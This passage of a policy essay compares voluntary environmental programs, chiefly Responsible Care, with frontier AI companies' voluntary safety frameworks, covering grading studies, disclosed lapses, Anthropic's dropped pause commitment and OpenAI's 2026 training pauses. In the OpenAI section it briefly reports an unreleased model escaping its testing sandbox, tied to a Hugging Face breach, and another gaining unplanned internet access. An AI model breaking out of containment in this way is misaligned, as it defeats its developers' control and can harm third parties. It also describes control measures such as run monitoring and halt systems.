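The industry's recent figures show a similar contrast. The rate of recordable injuries and illnesses among members' employees has fallen by 26% since 2017, and members' most serious process safety events have fallen by 24%, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026). Over roughly the same period, their emissions of hazardous air pollutants fell by only 6%, according to the Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

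In *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), the association also says its members are five times safer than manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. These comparisons don't measure the program's effect. Members tend to be larger companies, which may have had better safety departments anyway, and the figures don't show how much non-members improved over the same years.

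### Outside audits

When Lenox's findings drew attention in 2002, Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, replied that the program had changed significantly that year. The association was replacing the codes with a single management system and adding third-party verification. Yosie also said that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognized Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind.

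In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later credited the association with responding by changing the program's leadership, adding outside checks and designing a way to discipline members. King also wrote that newer research seemed to show a benefit, but the main environmental study King cited appeared in 2005, too early to test the audits.

The association launched mandatory certification in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Independent auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. Auditors check whether the company has a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but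 they do not require a particular level of emissions.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, though, so a moderate improvement would be difficult to detect.

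The audits may have had effects that these comparisons missed. The 2013 draft reports signs that members cut their emissions in 2009 and 2010, which could be a delayed benefit of the audits or a result of the recession. The draft also left out plants that moved into or out of the program. If the prospect of an audit drove careless companies away, membership would have become a better sign of good performance, but the study would have missed this effect.

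Outside audits have had better results elsewhere. The association modeled its certification on the ISO 14001 standard, and the two studies of ISO 14001 that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified plants. The results may differ because companies choose to adopt ISO 14001, whereas the association required all its members to get certified.

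### The disaster was not enough

Responsible Care did no better than 33/50 at reducing toxic releases and may have done worse. Estimates for 33/50 range from no clear effect to a large reduction, while those for Responsible Care range from no clear effect to an increase. A disaster was not enough to make this program reduce pollution, so the weak results of programs launched without one can't be explained simply by its absence. Responsible Care shared other weaknesses with those programs. It had no real penalties and, until 2005, no mandatory outside checks. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded after the Three Mile Island accident, is usually cited as the success, but it had plant inspections, insurance tied to membership and the backing of a federal regulator, all of which Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s.

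Responsible Care is only one program, and comparing members with non-members can't show how Bhopal affected the industry as a whole. Non-members may have cut their emissions because of the TRI, which Bhopal helped bring about. The TRI data also begin in 1987, so they don't cover the first two years after the leak, when companies may have made their most urgent changes.

Bhopal may also have led companies to improve safety more than they reduced pollution. If the accident estimates are roughly right, companies worked hardest to prevent the kind of event that had frightened them, and preventing it was also in their financial interest. The program did little to reduce routine emissions, which had not caused the crisis.

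## Voluntary safety frameworks at frontier AI companies

Since 2023, many of the companies that build the most capable AI models have voluntarily published a frontier AI safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches them. No major AI accident preceded these frameworks. Each company writes its own and mostly judges its own compliance, and until 2026 a company that broke its framework faced no fine. Companies have still kept some of their promises at considerable cost, but have missed or weakened others.

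### How a framework works

A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first lists the harms it wants to prevent, typically biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. It decides how much risk it will accept. For each harm, it then sets a capability threshold, a measurable sign that a model could cause that harm. It also sets a standard that its safeguards must meet once a model reaches the threshold. If the safeguards fall short, the company stops developing or releasing the model until they meet the standard.

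OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

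Some safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get from the model. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned four layers of the second kind: checks on who gets access, filters that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for misuse, and a rapid response to new ways of tricking the model.

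Tests can miss abilities that a model shows only when testers prompt it to reason step by step, or let it try several times and take the best answer. The model may also improve before the next test. Anthropic's first framework therefore called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later admitted that it could not confidently predict the effects of such an increase with its methods.

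### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following July. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to protect model weights, to reward people who reported flaws, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

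Anthropic published the first framework that September. In October, OpenAI said in a statement for the UK's AI safety summit that it was developing one (summarized by the document archive AGORA in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*), and it published the framework in December. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), Google DeepMind also had one by September 2024, and another 13 companies had signaled that they would publish theirs by February 2025. That deadline came from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies pledged to governments that they would write frameworks.

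By the end of 2025, Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies that had kept the Seoul pledge and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

The White House commitments are closest to the type of environmental program called a public voluntary program, because a government asked for them. The companies' frameworks are of the unilateral type. Responsible Care at least had one set of codes for the whole chemical industry, whereas each AI company chooses its own thresholds.

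Both sets of promises were made without a disaster to prompt them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, describes the task as preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies can't safely learn from accidents as older industries did, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible.

The companies expected regulation, and said they would keep the White House commitments until rules on the same issues came into force. Federal rules became less likely when President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments remained in place.

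### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every case, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%.

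Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. This looks like the pattern that Delmas and Montes-Sancho reported for early and late joiners of Climate Challenge, but signing early may not explain the higher scores. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The six include some of the world's largest technology companies, which have more staff to run such programs and write about them. Because Inflection is the only July signatory outside the Forum, the data can't separate the effect of signing early from that of being a leading developer.

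The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. The companies did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that don't make models that generate audio or images got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

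The scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail can help attackers. The scores also can't show whether signing changed what companies did, because there is no baseline from before July 2023 and no comparison group. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish progress reports that would help outsiders judge what the companies would have done without the commitments.

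### How much the frameworks promise

For the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The table shows the eight companies that also appear in the White House study.

| Company | Public evidence of meeting White House commitments (end of 2024) | Grade for its own framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|
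| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The columns rank the companies in a similar order, but the levels aren't comparable. The first measures whether a company has shown that it did what it promised, and the second measures how much it promised. Stelling and colleagues also chose a deliberately demanding standard, taken from industries that have managed serious risks for decades. They estimate that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which is a better guide to what is feasible than the full standard.

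The ranking also depends on the grader. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%. AI Lab Watch, which graded a wider range of safety work than just the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%.

No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider often couldn't tell whether the company had broken its promise. The same problem made it hard to identify free-riding among ski resorts that had endorsed the Sustainable Slopes charter. Seven of the 12 companies got no credit for internal audit. Several measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which would let the whole industry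 lower its standards together.

The grades also count promises whether or not companies keep them. Elon Musk's company xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. An early draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

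### Who checks

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, employees can report suspected violations, and a policy prohibits retaliation against them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect members of Anthropic's board, has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

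In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four lapses in the first year of its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and not designed the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. That change may have been sensible, but it shows that a company that writes its own rules can relax a deadline after missing it.

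Anthropic made a more serious admission in August 2026, when it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch misuse, and said it had not noticed the gap earlier. It also raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the mistakes were no worse than one would expect, but that Anthropic's decision to reveal them all was surprising.

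Companies are hard to compare because some disclose more than others. Anthropic has more known lapses than most of its competitors partly because it publishes more about itself, and companies that publish little may have done worse.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

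An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This is Olson's problem again. If one company pauses, it bears the whole burden, and the world is little safer if its rivals carry on. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. It mostly replaced the promise to pause with duties to plan and disclose. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports covering all its deployed models, and the policy has rules for external review. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development and deployment where needed if it has a significant lead and has not contained the risk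 of a catastrophe. In April it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

Anthropic made the change when a requirement in the old policy was close to applying. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid this requirement, and the company had already begun writing similar reports voluntarily.

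In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted AI companies' safety promises at all. The new policy is weaker in the most important respect, because Anthropic now promises to hold back only if it is well ahead of its competitors. However, outsiders can check disclosure more easily than a promise about a future emergency, and they soon began to do so.

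### An understated acceleration

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In the first, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It considered the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, for example, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

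The second report, in August, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
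- automation could plausibly explain the speed-up, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

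In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The public statement was literally true on the 1.97 figure, but readers would still have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic privately believed.

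Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier if it had referred to researchers' productivity. In April the company had clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve, not in the productivity of its researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this review, estimates that doubling the rate of improvement would require making researchers perhaps ten times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

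In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Outsiders learned of the understatement only because Anthropic let METR see the private report, and the terms of such access have varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. For the November work, METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something important. It used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting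 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's word for the conclusion.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a company will follow its framework when doing so is expensive. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Nobody outside the company had forced it to reach its conclusion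 about Astra, and the model had not caused an accident.

Some weeks earlier, however, another OpenAI model, which was unreleased, had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests models, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The incident involved a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one at a time.

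On August 18, OpenAI announced broader measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

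The framework explains only part of this. It required safeguards during Astra's development, but OpenAI described the August measures as a response to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident, and said it needed to go beyond the existing framework. The company also acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI might not have gone as far without the incident, so its record somewhat supports the idea that companies act most decisively after something goes wrong.

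The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, also followed an incident. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Giving up a planned release sets a company back in a competitive market, and this time OpenAI did so because of a test result rather than a known incident. But outsiders can't tell whether a published commitment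 required the decision or OpenAI's leaders chose to make it. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working toward its aspiration of full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

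This account comes mainly from OpenAI's own statements. Companies have an interest in describing their restraint as principled, and some of the delay may have come from technical problems that OpenAI would have had to fix anyway. Still, these actions go well beyond symbolic cooperation, since a company that wanted only the reputation benefit of a framework would probably not have halted its most valuable training runs.

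### What is now law

The frameworks have become a basis for legislation in the European Union, California and New York, according to GovAI, so they are no longer purely voluntary.

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's voluntary code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Under the Act's timetable, they took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

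California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Such fines distinguish the law from voluntary programs whose members could break their promises without penalty, but they are small compared with the cost of delaying a model, and Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

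Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It also requires large developers to have safety frameworks, but it will not take effect until January 1, 2027.

Companies have responded to these laws by writing a second document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded its voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) followed in May and covers the company's obligations in California and the EU. It states that OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Keeping the two documents separate may let a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine if it falls short. Regulators may also be able to enforce only the less ambitious document, while the most important thresholds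 and pauses remain voluntary.

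## What the environmental results predict for AI safety frameworks

The table compares the main environmental programs covered so far, with the frontier AI safety frameworks in the last row. "Penalty" means a penalty for members that fell short of what they had promised.

| Program | After a disaster? | Outside pressure | Checks | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | No, but its data came from a post-Bhopal law | Public TRI data, coming air rules | Mandatory TRI reports | None | Disputed: no clear effect to a cut of over 45% |
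| Climate Challenge | No | Weak prospect of rules | Self-reporting | None | CO₂ per MWh about 2% lower, not significant |
| Climate Wise | No | Weak | Self-reporting | None | Energy spending changed by probably under 5% |
| 1605(b) registry | No | Hope of future credits | Self-reporting | None | Little or none; electricity spending perhaps 4–8% lower in manufacturing |
| Climate Leaders | No | Weak | EPA or outside review of inventories | Removal, never used for slow progress | Effect on emissions unknown; 35% of earlier members had no goal |
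| WasteWise | No | Weak | None | None | Effect on waste unknown; 12–20% of members reported |
| Sustainable Slopes | No | Possible limits on expansion | None | None | No better overall, better on saving resources |
| Strategic Goals | No | Proposed wastewater rule | Resource center tracked progress | None | Too imprecise to tell |
| Tox-Minus | No | Letter from the state regulator | TRI and annual reports | None | Inconclusive |
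| Chicago Climate Exchange | No | Prospect of a national cap | Independent verification | Buying allowances | Lower emissions in one sample, mainly from lower output |
| Responsible Care | Yes | Public anger, fear of new rules | Outside audits only from 2005 | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Emissions no better or worse; perhaps fewer accidents |
| AI safety frameworks | No | New laws in three jurisdictions | Mostly self-assessment, some outside review | None until 2026, now some fines | Effect unknown |

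Only one of the environmental programs began after a disaster, and only one penalized members for missing a target, so the table can't isolate the effect of a disaster or of penalties. It does show that members seldom had anything to lose by doing nothing. The same was true of AI companies until recently.

### How large an effect to expect

Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a 2007 book of case studies on seven programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their summary in *Resources*, "How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work", puts the effects at between zero and 28%. The effects of energy and climate programs range from zero to 10% and are typically close to 5%.

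The 28% figure is for 33/50 alone and is doubtful. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) also gives Khanna and Damon's estimate as 28%, but Innes and Sam put the figure at under 19%.

Denmark's energy agreements help test what a penalty adds. From 1996, energy-intensive firms got back almost all of a new green tax if they signed an agreement, and had to repay the rebate if they broke it. Studies found energy savings of 2–8%, though the upper figure was based on few firms. Germany's cement industry made its first promises with no reward or threat, and its fuel efficiency improved no faster than it had over the previous two decades. Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that stronger incentives greatly increased the number of participants but only slightly increased what each one did.

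Coglianese and Nash give pressure more weight, concluding that voluntary programs work best when backed by strong community pressure and a threat of regulation, although even then the effects are small. They note that the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 33/50 chemicals before it launched the program. They also report that most of the gains credited to the Strategic Goals Program came before it began, and that only water discharges, the subject of the threatened rule, kept falling throughout.

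Separating the effect per member from the number of members makes the two reviews easier to reconcile. Coglianese and Nash take this framework from an earlier review, Coglianese and Borck's *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2009). Suppose each member cuts its emissions by 5%. If members produce 20% of an industry's emissions, the industry's total falls by 1%. If a threat of regulation brings in more companies, so that members produce 90%, the total falls by 4.5%, even though each member still cuts its emissions by 5%.

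Low membership limited many environmental programs. The EPA's Performance Track, which set stricter entry conditions than most, had about 575 members at its peak out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. This is less of a problem for AI frameworks, since most leading Western developers have one. The frameworks' value depends mainly on how much they change what each company does.

The reviews suggest that a voluntary program without strong penalties will improve its members' performance by 0 to 10%. That range is an inference from studies of environmental programs, and the percentage can't be applied to AI because there is no agreed unit for measuring the risk from an AI model. The more useful lesson is that members usually made modest changes that cost them little.

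### Recent evidence from climate pledges

Most of the programs in the table date from the 1990s and 2000s. Newer research on corporate climate targets covers far more companies and mostly matches the older results.

In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied pledges to reach net zero emissions by around mid-century. Of 1,972 large companies, 70 had made such a pledge by 2019 and 1,236 by 2024. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they found that emissions tended to fall after a pledge, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies improved some of the more demanding management practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios. These improvements often began in the year before the pledge, so the pledge may have resulted from the change rather than caused it.

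Expired targets are a better test than a pledge for 2050, which may not require much action in its first three years. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. They found that 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped mentioning them. Finnair, for example, dropped its 2020 target from its financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

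The media covered only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found no significant investor reaction and no change in the companies' environmental ratings, although ratings and press coverage had improved when companies first announced the targets. In the first section's terms, companies received *M*, the benefit of membership, at the start, while *pL*, the expected loss from exposure, was close to zero. The 61% success rate is better than this would suggest, but nobody knows how many of the successful companies would have hit their targets anyway.

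Companies also made more progress where they could buy a solution. *Market Masquerades?* (Coen, Herman and Pegram, 2023) examined 18 climate initiatives among the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Joining more initiatives had little or no effect on companies' direct emissions, but did reduce emissions from the energy they purchased. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar contrast among large US companies with targets. Between 2021 and 2025, direct emissions were flat or rising at 58% of these companies, while emissions from purchased energy were flat or rising at 40%. A company can lower its reported emissions from purchased energy by signing a contract for renewable power.

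Outside validation of targets may help. *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) reports causal evidence that companies cut emissions after adopting targets validated by the Science Based Targets initiative. But Dietz and Hastreiter, summarizing other recent studies of the initiative, describe limited average effects in the short term and large differences between companies that join and those that don't.

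### Five predictions, tested on AI companies

The environmental record suggests five predictions about what AI companies will do if they behave like members of other voluntary programs. These predictions are inferred from the environmental results, and none of the cited authors made them. Because the AI evidence was already known when they were drawn up, they test how well the analogy fits, but less strongly than real forecasts would.

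Adopting a framework late is at most a weak sign that a company will promise less and do less. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored higher than later ones, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI, the first to publish frameworks, have the highest grades, but Google DeepMind was early too and scored much lower. The environmental evidence is also mixed. Dietz and Hastreiter found that early adopters of net zero pledges did better on some measures and later adopters did better on others.

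Climate Leaders members took years to set goals, so AI companies will probably also delay steps that have no firm deadline. Most frameworks leave room for such delays. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies at 10% or less on stating how often they would test their models, and found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The Seoul pledge did set a deadline, but a third of the companies that signed it missed that deadline by at least ten months and faced few consequences.

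If AI companies behave like the utilities in the 1605(b) registry, they will also report selectively. All 16 White House signatories described their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitment listed. No framework promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But some disclosures were unflattering, including Anthropic's admissions about its own lapses and OpenAI's announcement about Astra. AI has no equivalent of the mandatory fuel reports that exposed the registry's bias, so companies may be reporting more selectively than outsiders have noticed.

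The prediction that companies take credit for what they would have done anyway is the hardest to test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that leading AI companies have invested more in safety than any law required. That counts in their favor, but it doesn't show that their commitments led them to invest more. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains one clear candidate for this kind of credit-taking. The things it promises to do regardless of what competitors do include maintaining a set of protections that it already had, according to GovAI. Texas Utilities similarly promised to keep running a nuclear plant. Anthropic's promise is worth more, because a company under pressure could save money by removing safeguards, whereas the utility had every reason to run its plant.

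Finally, the environmental results suggest that companies will weaken or drop commitments that become expensive. In a poll that Jones reports, 55% of sustainability executives named cost or competing uses of capital as a likely reason to change or delay a climate target. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause fits this prediction well. GovAI points out that the promise always had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened before dropping the promise. The first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", and the second applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also moved a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing its models from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

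OpenAI's training pauses and its shelving of a model in 2026 go against the prediction. OpenAI was not simply following a written policy in these cases, but very few members of the environmental programs are known to have made similar sacrifices.

### When would a company delay a release?

The model in the first section helps explain why a company might keep an expensive promise in one case and break it in another. Suppose a company's framework requires it to delay a new AI model for two months until the safeguards are ready. The numbers below are all invented.

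The delay would cost the company $600 million (*c*), made up of $200 million in lost sales and $400 million in business that moves to rivals. Releasing the model early would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, but the company could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt. Avoiding the extra risk is therefore worth 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million to the company (*s*). If it releases early, there is a 20% chance (*p*) that outsiders find out it broke its framework, and being found out would cost it $1 billion (*L*).

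Delaying is worth 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = $300 million to the company, half its cost, so the company releases the model. The delay would prevent $1 billion of expected damage worldwide. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of delaying ($ million) | Cost of delaying ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 600 | Release |
| A $1 million fine if exposed | 300.2 | 600 | Release |
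| A fine of 3% of a $40 billion turnover if exposed | 540 | 600 | Release |
| Outside auditors raise the chance of exposure to 60% | 700 | 600 | Delay |
| No rival is close behind | 300 | 200 | Delay |

The two fines correspond to the maximum for one violation in California and the usual maximum in the EU. With these numbers, the California fine makes almost no difference, and even the EU fine is not quite enough unless regulators are more likely to discover the violation. The last row resembles the promise Anthropic kept, to delay if it has a significant lead.

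In this model, companies also can't solve the problem just by agreeing to wait. If they all delay, each loses only $200 million. But a company that breaks the agreement avoids that loss and can take customers from the others. If those customers are worth $400 million, keeping the agreement again costs the company $600 million, so it will release its AI model unless someone enforces the agreement.

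The model leaves out managers and employees who want to prevent a disaster for its own sake. OpenAI's pauses suggest that such motives matter, or that the company expected to lose more from another incident than the model's numbers imply.

### Reasons for more optimism

The biggest advantage AI safety frameworks have over the environmental programs is probably that they cover so few companies. Every partner in the EPA's small aluminum program reported, compared with about one in eight in WasteWise. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects that an official self-regulator for AI would have perhaps a dozen members, few enough for the public and a government agency to watch closely. Journalists and researchers already do some of this monitoring. Anthropic's change of policy was in the news at once, while almost nobody noticed when 88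 companies missed their climate targets.

Employees may add to the pressure. Thomas mentions a series of prominent resignations over safety, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring. A chemical company in the 1990s could replace most of its staff more easily than an AI company can replace its leading researchers. But the resignations show that staff who objected did not get what they wanted.

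There is less reason to count on customers. Innes and Sam found no evidence that firms joined 33/50 to attract green consumers, and skiers seemed to choose resorts for the snow. Businesses that buy AI may care more, since a model that leaks data or exceeds its instructions can harm them directly. That would give AI companies a reason to prevent everyday failures, but not necessarily rare disasters that mostly hurt other people.

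AI legislation is also further along than climate legislation was during Climate Challenge. If Coglianese and Nash are right that regulatory threats are important, AI frameworks should do better than that program. Harrison and Antweiler's Canadian study is a reason for caution, because the companies it studied responded much more to actual rules than to threatened ones.

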